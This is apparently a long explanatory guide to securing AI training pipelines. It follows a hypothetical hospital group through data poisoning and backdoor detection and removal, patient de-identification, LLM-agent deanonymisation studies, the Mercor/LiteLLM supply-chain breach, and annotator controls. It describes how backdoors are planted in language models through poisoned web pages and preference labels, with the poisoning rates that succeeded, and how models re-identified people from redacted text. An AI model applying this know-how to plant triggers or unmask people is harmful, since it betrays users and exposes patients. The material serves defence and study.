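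A matching hash shows only that a page hasn't changed since it was checked. If the planted text was already there, the hash will still match. Medical pages also change for good reasons, and a hospital that rejected every altered page would train on old dosage advice. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies from different dates and treating pages where users have added text as higher-risk, which would leave fewer pages to review.

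Another defence is to limit how much any one source contributes. The Chinese draft on training data, in CSET's translation, requires several different sources for each type of data and counts text in one language as a single type. A provider could meet that rule with one enormous source and one tiny one, so a cap on each source's share is stricter. But a percentage cap looks weak given the results showing that a fixed number of planted pages can be enough, however large the dataset. If the hospital group allowed no website to supply more than 0.1% of its pages, one site could still supply 10,000, or 40 times the 250 that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. A cap below 250 pages would exclude most of the content of large health sites, and an attacker could still spread the planted text over many sites. Caps are more useful against a single bad supplier or a compromised site that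 would otherwise dominate a topic.

Quality filters remove a lot of text but hardly distinguish planted text from the rest. Graf and colleagues simulated comments on real web pages, without posting anything, and ran them through the open-source filters behind a well-known training dataset. The filters kept 5.5% of the pages whose planted comments got through text extraction, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. Since only 3.4% of pages had comments and extraction dropped some of them, they estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would end up in the training data. That is a higher share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of the documents in that dataset. Companies with other filters may get different results, and the estimate ignores websites' defences against automated posting.

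The most practical measure is to strip comments from pages before extracting the text, or to filter them separately. The hospital group would lose little because it wants the articles on health sites. It could also have a model rewrite pages before training, as some developers do. In the simulations, rewriting removed the cruder kinds of poison but left the substance of about two-thirds of the planted false claims intact.

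Filters that look for harmful content also have limits. Working at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that harmful training data can pass a screen similar to those the company uses in production. Anthropic researchers warned in 2025 that filtering text written by another model might fail even in principle, because subtle statistical patterns can carry a trait that is not visible in the content.

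### Looking for a backdoor in the trained model

Some planted text will probably get through, so a provider can also examine the model itself. Microsoft's scanner, *Trigger in the Haystack*, tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output and raised no alarm on 13 clean ones. These are good results, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

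The scanner lets the suspect model generate text freely and relies on the memorised trigger appearing in the output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 free outputs was related to Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

Other methods look for the traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model's parameters. One such method, described in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), recovered the trigger in all 12 cases in which simulated attackers had pushed the signal deeper into the network. An earlier version of the method recovered it in eight. This could help the hospital group check a fine-tuned model from a supplier, but it probably wouldn't reveal a backdoor from pre-training, because there would be no clean earlier model to compare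 against.

A simpler approach is to try many possible triggers and look for odd behaviour. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) applied it to adapters, small files of extra parameters that people share to customise a model. The test flagged every poisoned adapter in a sample of six, even when its prompts did not include the real trigger. But detection generally improved as the prompts came closer to the trigger, so success depends partly on guessing what kind of phrase the attacker chose.

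Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. Turning off the features that best detected the trigger rarely stopped the switch, while turning off certain others did, so the best features for detecting a backdoor may not be the ones to turn off to disable it. Finding these features also required examples of triggered prompts, which a provider with an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

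### Training a backdoor away

Further training on clean data sometimes works against a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took models that switched from English to German after a trigger and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's backdoor to below 30%, and longer training brought the rate close to zero in a smaller open model. But this training targeted the exact behaviour that the backdoor produced, and a provider who doesn't know what the attacker wanted can't write such examples.

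General clean training is less dependable. Souly and colleagues found that more clean pre-training weakened a backdoor slowly, and that fine-tuning on 100,000 harmless examples almost removed one planted at the start of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived training on about 150,000 clean example answers and two further stages of training. The results may differ because of the type of backdoor or how the models learned it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also reports better removal with targeted latent adversarial training, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. Whichever method a provider uses, it can't directly confirm that an unknown backdoor is gone, because that test requires the trigger.

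### Checking a downloaded model

Because the hospital group starts from an open-weight model, it could inherit a backdoor even if its own 10 million pages are clean. It first checks that the downloaded file matches the hash the makers published. A match rules out tampering in transit but not poison in the original training data. To assess that data, the group depends on what the makers disclose about their sources and checks.

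The group can then run a scanner, preferably after testing it on a model with a known backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) describes models that researchers pre-trained with harmless language-switching triggers for this kind of study. If the scanner can't find those triggers, a clean result on the hospital's model means little. Microsoft's scanner was evaluated only on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and many open-weight models are larger.

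In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor was often almost undetectable in the pre-trained model, which hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. At 1.7 billion parameters, the success rate in 32 attempts with the ordinary trigger rose from 2.9% after pre-training to 55.9% after clean fine-tuning. The hospital group should therefore repeat its checks after its own fine-tuning, even if the downloaded model passed and the fine-tuning data are clean.

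Hu and colleagues think controlling what an agent does is more practical than guaranteeing clean data. They recommend giving it few permissions, isolating it from other systems and asking a person to confirm risky actions. An assistant that can only search hospital documents can't download and run an attacker's program, although it could still tell a patient the wrong dose.

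## Removing personal details before training

The hospital group's 200,000 patient messages contain about a million identifiers, and a model can memorise any that remain when training starts. To remove them, staff list the details to look for, software finds them, and the group decides whether to delete or replace each one. People then measure how many the software missed and test whether anyone can still recognise the patients.

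### Deciding what to look for

A direct identifier, such as a phone number or hospital record number, can identify a person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as an age, town or diagnosis, only narrows the possibilities, but several together can identify someone. As a starting point, HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lists 18 types of identifier, including names, dates and record numbers.

A general list leaves out details that only local people recognise. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Houston. With instructions based on the HIPAA list, the model with the best overall score missed 211 identifiers, 61 of which were local details such as the hospital's abbreviation, "TCH", or the name of a building. Naming these kinds of detail in the instructions cut the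 61 misses to 13. The hospital group should ask its receptionists and nurses for local nicknames before it configures any software.

Even experts label personal details differently. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two public test sets under one written definition. In one set, the relabelling removed 59% to 86% of the original labels for five types of identifier, mostly because nothing in the text showed what the number was. For example, the original annotators had marked a code as a passport number in a sentence that only told someone to bring it. Two language models used as judges chose the new labels in only about 70% of the disputed cases, so neither version is definitive. A detector's published score therefore depends partly on which labels the testers used.

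Some private information contains no identifiers. A patient who writes "I haven't told my husband about the test" has disclosed something sensitive, but a search for names and numbers would find nothing. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that what is private in free text depends on context, so no written specification can define it. On this view, cleaning text lowers the risk by an unknown amount but can't guarantee privacy.

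### Finding the details

Two measures describe how well software finds identifiers. Recall is the share of real identifiers that it finds, and precision is the share of its removals that really were identifiers:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{identifiers found}}{\text{all identifiers}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{identifiers found}}{\text{everything removed}}$$

Low recall exposes patients. Low precision damages the text, for example when the software mistakes Parkinson's disease for a surname.

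The oldest method uses patterns, which are rules for details with a regular shape, such as ten digits in a row. A trained recogniser is a small model that has learned from labelled text to mark names, places and dates. A general language model can do the same job from written instructions. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, compared all three on intensive-care nursing notes in which earlier researchers had replaced the real identifiers with realistic fakes. These were the results on the half of the notes used for development, which contained 844 identifiers:

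| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| Recogniser trained on clinical notes | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| Language model | 95.6% | 87.6% |
| Recogniser and language model together | 98.7% | 57.1% |

The language model returns a list of the exact words it flags as identifying. Ordinary software then searches the note for those words and ignores any that don't appear there. If one detector fails, the toolkit returns nothing, so nobody mistakes a partly cleaned note for a finished one. The model runs on a single graphics card inside the hospital and takes about 0.4 seconds per note. At that speed, the group could process its 200,000 messages in less than a day.

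Asking the same model to double-check its own findings worked badly. Precision rose by 3.3 percentage points, but recall fell by 24.6.

On the other half of the notes, the combination with the highest recall missed 10 of 889 identifiers and had a precision of about 54%. A version without the recogniser had 96.5% recall and 83.2% precision. At these rates, the hospital group could miss about 11,000 identifiers and remove 830,000 harmless pieces of text with the first version, or miss 35,000 and remove 195,000 with the second. There would probably be fewer harmless removals in practice, because the nursing notes contained less than one identifier each on average and the patients' messages contain five. The first version looks better for this data because the group can restore a wrongly removed drug name more easily than a patient's privacy.

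In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model for this task that can run on a laptop and detects eight categories of private detail. OpenAI (2026) reported 98.1% recall and 96.8% precision on a synthetic multilingual test, after correcting errors in the test's labels. On synthetic medical and legal questions, recall fell to 79.5% and precision to 41.4%. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, used stricter matching on the medical questions and got similar results, with 81.8% recall and 32.4% precision, while the older and much larger GPT-4o reached 94.9% recall. The low precision is partly due to the labels in this test, which cover only the person asking the question, so flagging details about any other patient or relative counts as a false alarm.

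OpenAI raised both figures to about 96% by fine-tuning Privacy Filter on a tenth of the medical and legal training examples. The hospital group could likewise fine-tune the model on a few hundred of its own labelled messages. OpenAI recommends testing on local data and keeping human review for medical text.

The group also knows who sent each message, an advantage that most of these tests leave out. Software can therefore search each message for that patient's name, birth date and phone number, including likely misspellings. It won't find mentions of a neighbour or a sister this way, because their details are not in the patient's record.

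### What 99% recall leaves behind

With one million identifiers and 99% recall, 10,000 identifiers remain. If the software misses each one independently, the chance that a message with five identifiers still contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

About 9,800 of the 200,000 messages would contain at least one missed identifier. Hardly any would contain two, so the number of affected messages is almost as large as the number of misses.

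In practice, misses cluster around the same people, because a patient's rare surname recurs in every message and someone who habitually misspells their street name will do so again. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is more likely to miss uncommon names, initials and regional naming customs. When a sentence named the type of detail before giving it, recall was 95.6% in English but 71.5% in Turkish. The model found 91.9% of phone numbers when the text introduced them as phone numbers, but 31.8% when the number stood alone. Recall was 67.4% for details with their digits spelled out as words.

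Suppose one message in ten is in a minority language, and the software finds 91.8% of the identifiers in those messages and 99.8% in the rest. Overall recall is still 99%, but about 35% of the minority-language messages would contain a missed identifier, compared with 1% of the others.

The choice of detector affects who bears this risk. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool that combines patterns with a trained recogniser, found 7% of the most sensitive details, such as religion and criminal offences, and only 2% of partial mentions, such as initials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77% of the most sensitive details and 84% of partial mentions.

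To measure the software's recall on its own messages, the hospital group can have people mark every identifier in a random sample and compare their marks with the software's. A sample of 1,000 messages would contain about 5,000 identifiers. If the software missed 50 of them, the group would estimate that 10,000 remain in the full set, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7,200 to 12,800. Clustering of missed identifiers widens the interval, so messages in minority languages need a separate sample.

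Human readers miss identifiers too. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites a study in which 14 clinicians marked identifiers in 130 notes and found between 63% and 94% of them. In the Houston study, language models removed 414 details that the human annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 of these and confirmed that all were real identifiers. Marking the confirmed terms wherever they appeared in ten of the notes raised the number of known identifiers in those notes from 1,531 to 1,758. The group's readers should therefore also check what the software flagged, or they may count correct removals as errors and overlook identifiers that all the human readers missed.

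### Choosing a treatment

Once the software has found a personal detail, the group has to decide what to do with it. For example, a message might read, "I'm Maria Keller, 47, from Lindau, and I had my biopsy on 3 March."

| Treatment | Result | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "I'm, from, and I had my biopsy on." | Every detail the software found | Broken sentences that the model may imitate |
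| Masking | "I'm [NAME], [AGE], from [TOWN]..." | The same details, while keeping their type | Placeholders in the model's replies; any missed name stands out as real |
| Consistent replacement | "I'm Anna Berger, 47, from Weilheim..." | Found details, and to some extent missed ones, which look like more fakes | False facts; a record linking real and fake names needs protection |
| Generalisation | "I'm in my forties, from southern Germany, and had a biopsy in spring." | Combinations of indirect identifiers | Exact ages, places and dates |
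| Synthetic records | A new message from an invented patient | The direct link between one record and one patient | Invented or distorted medical facts; possible copying from real messages |

Masking is simple, but training on realistic replacements can give better results. *Robust Privacy Amidst Innovation with Large Language Models* (2024) found that synthetic clinical notes were generally more useful for assigning diagnosis codes when researchers had replaced the placeholders with dummy details. Such replacements also seem hard to reverse. In *SurrogateShield* (2026), a Claude model tried to recover the original details from messages containing replacements and failed in all 100 queries. However, this result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and the test didn't check whether the rest of a message could identify a person.

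Using the same replacement name throughout a dataset can create a risk. If Maria Keller becomes Anna Berger in every message she sent, anyone who obtains the dataset can piece together her whole history. Using a new name in each message avoids this, and the hospital group loses little because its assistant learns mainly from single exchanges. The software can also shift every date in a message by the same number of days, which preserves the time between a biopsy and its result.

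Deciding how far to generalise a personal detail needs a clinician's judgement. "In her forties" is precise enough for most advice about back pain, but "a young child" is too vague for a question about a dose. The group can generalise the town and keep the exact age when it affects the answer.

### Recognising people without their names

A message might reveal that its writer is a woman in her forties who lives in a town of 20,000 people and has a disease that affects one person in 2,000. About ten people in the town have the disease, of whom around five are women and perhaps one is a woman in her forties. If the software replaces the town with a county of 500,000 people, the description fits nearly 20 women.

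*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing someone's gender counts as much towards recall as removing their exact date of birth, which reveals far more. The researchers tested 12 cleaning tools on synthetic texts based on US census records, then had a language model try to infer details from the cleaned text. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or if they estimated that fewer than five people shared the inferred traits. The re-identification rate was 44% when the original text gave identifiers in their usual form and 69% when it gave them in unusual forms.

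Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, measured how much an attacker who already knows a little about someone could learn from a cleaned dataset. They gave a simulated attacker three reworded facts from each original record. A search model found the cleaned record that best matched those facts, and a language model judged how much of the original information that record still revealed. One dataset consisted of patient descriptions from medical exam questions. They tested whether the cleaned descriptions were still useful by having a model answer the exam questions from them.

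| Treatment | Information still recoverable | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing identifiers | 74% | 67% |
| Repeated rewriting against a model that guesses personal traits | 47% | 62% |
| Synthetic records | 48% | 61% |
| Synthetic records with differential privacy | 10% | 42% |
| No patient description at all | not measured | 44% |

The 74% figure doesn't mean an attacker could name 74% of patients. The exam patients are invented, and much of what remained was symptoms and test results, which a medical assistant has to learn from. A more direct measure is how often the attacker found the right record, which was 79% of the time after cleaning with the Azure tool and 92% with no cleaning.

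Synthetic records were about as revealing as carefully rewritten ones. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of any one record, gave much better protection, but the resulting descriptions were worse than having none. The synthetic text came from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so a current model might produce more useful records at the same level of privacy.

Other experiments have tried to name real people. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues selected 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of each person's posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people and wrongly named 25, for $1 to $4 per profile. It also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interviews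 that Anthropic had partly redacted before publication, though the researchers could only check those matches by hand.

In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system found 45.1% of the right accounts at a setting where 99% of its answers were correct. An older statistical method found 0.1%. The researchers acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than most.

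Masking names does little against AI agents that can search the web. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models identified about 48% of these people. Wen and Li then masked named people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose subjects had been identified, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of them. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, but some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. Three open-weight models could identify 15% to 28% of the subjects without searching the web.

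These people had an unusually large public presence. When Wen and Li attacked all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they verified only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most patients would probably be as hard for a stranger to find, but a former partner or a colleague may already know about the biopsy. An attacker with access to hospital records has an even easier task. In *DIRI* (2024), a language model system matched 9% of patients in a database of several thousand to their clinical notes, even after every identifier that current tools detected had been masked.

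The hospital group can run this last attack itself before training. On its own computers, it gives a model a sample of cleaned messages and the patient database, and asks which patient wrote each message. Staff then identify the details that led to each correct match and generalise them throughout the dataset. The repeated rewriting in Xin and colleagues' comparison automated a similar process, but it targeted a fixed list of traits, such as age and occupation, and worked less well on other information.

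### Pseudonymised data, anonymous data and consent

Under the GDPR, the European data protection law, data are pseudonymised if someone with additional information, such as a list of real and fake names, can connect them to a person again. These are still personal data. Data are anonymous, and exempt from the GDPR, only if nobody can identify the person directly or indirectly by means they are reasonably likely to use. According to Krčo and colleagues, the UK's standard for health data treats a dataset as anonymous if every combination of recorded traits fits at least five people. UK guidance also says that anyone testing anonymity must consider what language models can do.

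The hospital group keeps the original messages on its clinics' computers and could match most cleaned messages to them. For the group, the cleaned messages are therefore probably pseudonymised, and it still needs a legal ground to train on them.

The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 requires separate consent for medical data, which means the patient must agree specifically to its use in training, not just to the clinic's general terms. In CSET's translation, the provider must obtain consent "and" comply with other circumstances set out in law, while the 2024 draft on training data has "or". The "or" fits better with China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which accepts some grounds other than consent, such as a legal duty. That law exempts anonymised information, but only if nobody can identify the person or restore the original. Replacing names while keeping the originals would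 not meet this test.

A trained model may contain personal data even after the provider has deleted the training set. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this in its Opinion 28/2024. KC and colleagues explain that whether a model counts as anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain them through queries. The Board requires both likelihoods to be insignificant, and regulators judge each model separately. Careful cleaning of the training data supports the hospital group's claim that its model is anonymous, but the group would also have to test the finished model with attacks and document the results.

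In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. Data protection law may not cover them when the recipient has no reasonable way to identify the people. Two months later the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR. The hospital group might therefore argue that cleaned messages are not personal data for a supplier who never receives the originals. That argument is harder to make now that an AI agent can investigate a profile for $1 to $4.

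## Protecting data and labels during manual annotation

The hospital group now sends its cleaned patient messages to 40 outside annotators. If the cleaning caught 99% of identifiers, an annotator who reads an equal share of the messages will see roughly 250 that it missed. The group also relies on the annotators' judgement, because the assistant will learn to give the kind of reply they write or prefer. A careless or dishonest annotator could leak patients' details or teach the assistant to give bad advice.

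### What annotators do and see

Annotators write example answers, rank the model's replies, label harmful material and review conversations from the live service. The draft of GB/T 45674, the Chinese annotation standard, separates functional annotation, which teaches a model to do tasks, from safety annotation, which makes its replies safer. In one of its safety examples, a user asks how to run a red light safely. The good reply explains that this is illegal and dangerous, and the bad reply advises the user to avoid the cameras.

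An annotator can't judge a reply about medicine without knowing the patient's symptoms, other medications and often their age, so some sensitive information has to stay in the messages. Safety annotators also see questions that the model handles badly, which an attacker could exploit, and instructions that reveal how the provider trains its model.

Business Insider reported in August 2025 that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot had seen users' names, phone numbers and email addresses. Meta replied that it limits the personal information contractors see and tells them how to handle any they see. In early 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that annotators in Kenya had watched footage from Meta's smart glasses that showed bank cards and people undressing. The wearers may have accepted terms that allow human review, but the other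 people they filmed had not.

Some annotation work uses the data of people who never used the product. *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) reported that workers for the annotation company Scale AI had combed through Instagram accounts to train AI.

A contractor can also expose its clients' instructions without a break-in. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had kept project documents for Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some were marked confidential, and others listed contractors' private email addresses and comments on their work. Scale AI said it had disabled public sharing from its systems and would investigate. Open links are convenient when thousands of remote workers come and go, but the company can't easily tell who still has them.

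Annotators often don't know who they work for or what the labels are for, according to Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*. The hospital group should at least tell its annotators that the messages come from real patients, since people may be less careful with text they think is made up.

### How attackers reached Mercor

In March 2026, attackers stole data from Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other professionals to produce training data. They started with Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI models, ran Trivy automatically when preparing its releases.

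*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, blames three weaknesses in that process. LiteLLM had not "pinned" the Trivy scanner to an exact version, so a compromised copy was able to run. All the steps shared one computing environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the compromised scanner could read.

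On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. They were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Some victims had LiteLLM only because other AI software had installed it. People who used LiteLLM's official ready-made package were safe because it pinned its components to specific versions.

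Forty minutes was long enough because so many systems install software automatically. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month. That averages about 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, although many would have been of an older version.

*AI Startup Mercor, Which Works With Open AI and Anthropic* (Alger, 2026) reported that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. In early April it was still unclear how the attackers had got from LiteLLM to Mercor's data. An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility.

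The amount stolen is much less certain than the breach. The figure of about four terabytes comes from court filings and the hackers' claims. According to The Next Web, the hackers claimed to have 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

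Mercor worked for several competing AI developers, so one breach could reveal how each of them selected data and instructed annotators. A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor and was investigating (Bindley, 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*). OpenAI also investigated but did not stop its projects.

By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, and Meta's pause was still in force. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits. It stayed in business, and by August it had bid millions of dollars for Spirit Airlines' internal data.

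LiteLLM now uses separate environments for testing, scanning and publishing, with credentials that expire quickly. It also plans to wait before adopting new versions of third-party software. A one-day wait would have been enough to avoid the malicious LiteLLM packages, but it also delays urgent security fixes. The hospital group can ask its annotation firm which of these measures it uses.

### Limiting what a breach can expose

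The group can't inspect all the software its annotation firm runs, so it should assume that some credentials will leak and limit what each credential can access. The draft of GB/T 45674 contains most of the necessary controls.

| Control in the draft | How the hospital group could apply it |
|---|---|
| Desensitise sensitive personal information | Clean the messages before sending them, and keep the originals and any list of real and fake names |
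| Limit access to assigned tasks | Show each annotator one message at a time from a share of 5,000 |
| Set export permissions | Let only the staff who assemble the training set download labels |
| Log access and changes | Raise an alarm when an account opens far more messages than it labels |
| Store safety annotations separately | Use another database with its own access rules and transmission channel |
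| Revoke access with a person's qualification | Close the account at the same moment, including any saved sessions |
| Dispose of data when the task ends | Put a deletion date in the contract, and include backups |

The last control, disposal, depends heavily on the contract. The draft requires the annotation firm to follow the contract's disposal terms, and requires deletion by default only for biometric and other sensitive data. It also requires a backup of the data awaiting annotation, so the firm will hold at least one extra copy that could be overlooked when the data is deleted.

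Safety annotations need separate storage because they are a collection of dangerous questions with good and bad answers. Someone who stole them could learn the model's weak points, and someone who edited them might weaken its refusals. The final version of the main standard, GB/T 45654-2025, recommends isolated storage for these annotations but doesn't require it.

Someone who stole one annotator's password could access 5,000 messages, of which about 245 would contain a missed identifier. But the LiteLLM malware also looked for database passwords, which could give an attacker access to the whole collection regardless of how the firm had divided the work.

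The best protection against that kind of theft is to give the firm less data at a time. If the group sent 10,000 messages a week and the firm deleted each batch once the labels came back, a thief would find about 490 messages with identifiers instead of the 9,800 in the whole collection. The job would take at least 20 weeks, and the annotators couldn't correct labels on earlier messages unless the hospital kept those messages itself and resent them when necessary.

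### Secured sites and home working

The draft of GB/T 45674 allows both central and dispersed annotation. At a central site, the firm has to mark off the work area and control who enters. When annotators work elsewhere, it has to secure each person's device and network connection.

One clear advantage of a secured site is that the firm can ban phones. An annotator at home can photograph the screen despite any restrictions on copying or exporting, and a relative may read a message over the annotator's shoulder. A remote desktop sends only a picture of the screen to the home computer, so it leaves no file there, but it doesn't prevent photographs.

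Letting annotators work from home makes it easier to hire people with scarce skills, such as nurses who speak a minority language and can spare five hours a week. If on-site work excluded them, the labels might be worse in the languages where the software misses most identifiers. Guarding the site also does not stop attackers from stealing credentials from the firm's servers.

The hospital group could reasonably divide the work. Annotators at home could rank replies to invented questions or to public health pages, while a smaller team read real patients' messages at a secured site. If some messages needed a home annotator's language skills, staff could first clean those messages by hand.

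### How corrupted preferences affect a model

Confidentiality controls do little to stop an annotator with authorized access from deliberately choosing the worse reply. Batzolis and colleagues treat annotation as a separate stage partly for this reason, and list label manipulation alongside data exposure and attacks on the annotation platform.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested how much a dishonest annotator could achieve by ranking replies. Their simulated attacker wrote harmful requests, added a secret trigger word to them and marked the more harmful reply as better, in order to make the model obey any harmful request containing the trigger.

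The reward model, which scores replies, was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons cut its accuracy at picking the harmless reply to a triggered request from 75% to 44%. The main model was much more resistant. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoor survived reinforcement learning only when the attacker poisoned about 5% of the comparisons.

If the hospital's 40 annotators share the work equally, each supplies 2.5% of the comparisons. One dishonest annotator could not corrupt 5% of them, and two could do so only by corrupting every comparison they supplied, which reviewers would probably notice.

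That reassurance is weaker for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer method that skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the comparisons. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment? Maybe More So Than You Think*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in DPO-trained models by poisoning 0.5% of the data, which is equal to a fifth of one hospital annotator's work.

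That low figure depended on picking the comparisons with the most influence on training. An annotator who receives messages at random can't choose from the whole dataset, so random assignment is a useful defence as well as a fair way to share the work. The group should also have different people write each request and rank the replies to it. Someone who only ranks can't insert a rare trigger word, although they could still favour a certain supplement whenever a patient mentions back pain.

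*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested preference poisoning on more than 20 models and found that larger models were not reliably more resistant. The poisoning also sometimes worked with triggers that had not appeared in the training data.

Users can also corrupt preference data if the provider trains on their ratings. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) had a simulated user ask a chatbot to choose at random between a normal reply and a poisoned one, then give a thumbs-up whenever the poisoned reply appeared. After training on these ratings, the model was more likely to repeat the planted content in ordinary conversations with other people.

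Nobody has trained or assessed the patients who rate the hospital assistant's replies, so the group could train on its annotators' rankings and use patient ratings only to choose which conversations the annotators examine.

### Separate reviewers and whole-batch rules

GB/T 45654-2025 requires at least two roles, annotators and reviewers, and forbids one person from holding both in the same task. The draft of GB/T 45674 adds arbitrators, who settle disagreements, and supervisors, who spot-check everyone else. Annotators must pass an assessment before they start, and the firm must periodically retrain and reassess them.

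Both documents are stricter about safety annotations than functional ones. Reviewers sample each batch of functional annotations. The main standard requires the firm to redo a batch if the sample contains inaccurate content, and to discard it if the sample contains illegal or unhealthy content. At least one reviewer must approve each safety annotation.

The draft also requires safety annotations to make up at least 30% of the annotated fine-tuning data, and the firm must discard the whole batch if more than 5% of them break the rules. If the hospital group ordered 20,000 examples, at least 6,000 would have to be safety annotations. With exactly 6,000, the firm would discard the batch if more than 300 broke the rules.

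The firm can count only the errors that reviewers find. Suppose 360 of the 6,000 safety annotations are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They will find 288, which is below the limit, so the firm will accept the batch. After the firm corrects those, 72 wrong annotations will remain.

Reviewers may also approve a label because it is already there. The group can reduce this by hiding the first label in a sample of items and asking the reviewer to label them from scratch. This gives the group two independent sets of labels to compare, and an arbitrator settles the disagreements.

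### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators each judge the same 1,000 replies, and each flags 100 as harmful. They agree on 900 replies. This 90% agreement rate can be misleading because most of it comes from the many replies that were obviously harmless.

| | Second annotator flags it | Second annotator passes it |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator flags it | 50 | 50 |
| First annotator passes it | 50 | 850 |

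Only half the replies that one annotator flagged were also flagged by the other. Cohen's kappa is a common measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both annotators flagged 10% of the replies at random. In that case, both would flag the same reply 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would pass it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so p_e is 0.82:

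$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the second annotator passed every reply without checking it, the two annotators would still agree on 90% of the replies, but kappa would be 0. The hospital group should therefore ask its annotation firm for kappa or the full table, rather than the percentage agreement.

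You can't tell from a low kappa which annotator is wrong, and the cause may be unclear instructions. For example, they may not specify whether a reply that omits a side effect counts as harmful. Labels can still be wrong when kappa is high, because two annotators can share a misconception or copy from each other.

### Hidden check items

To measure correctness directly, a supervisor can mix in items whose right answers clinicians have already agreed. The annotators don't know which items these are. An annotator who mislabels 5% of items at random has this chance of getting at least one of 20 check items wrong:

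$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

One missed check item is therefore weak evidence that an annotator is doing bad work. If all 40 annotators had a 5% error rate, about 26 would miss at least one item, so a firm that dismissed people for a single miss would lose most of them.

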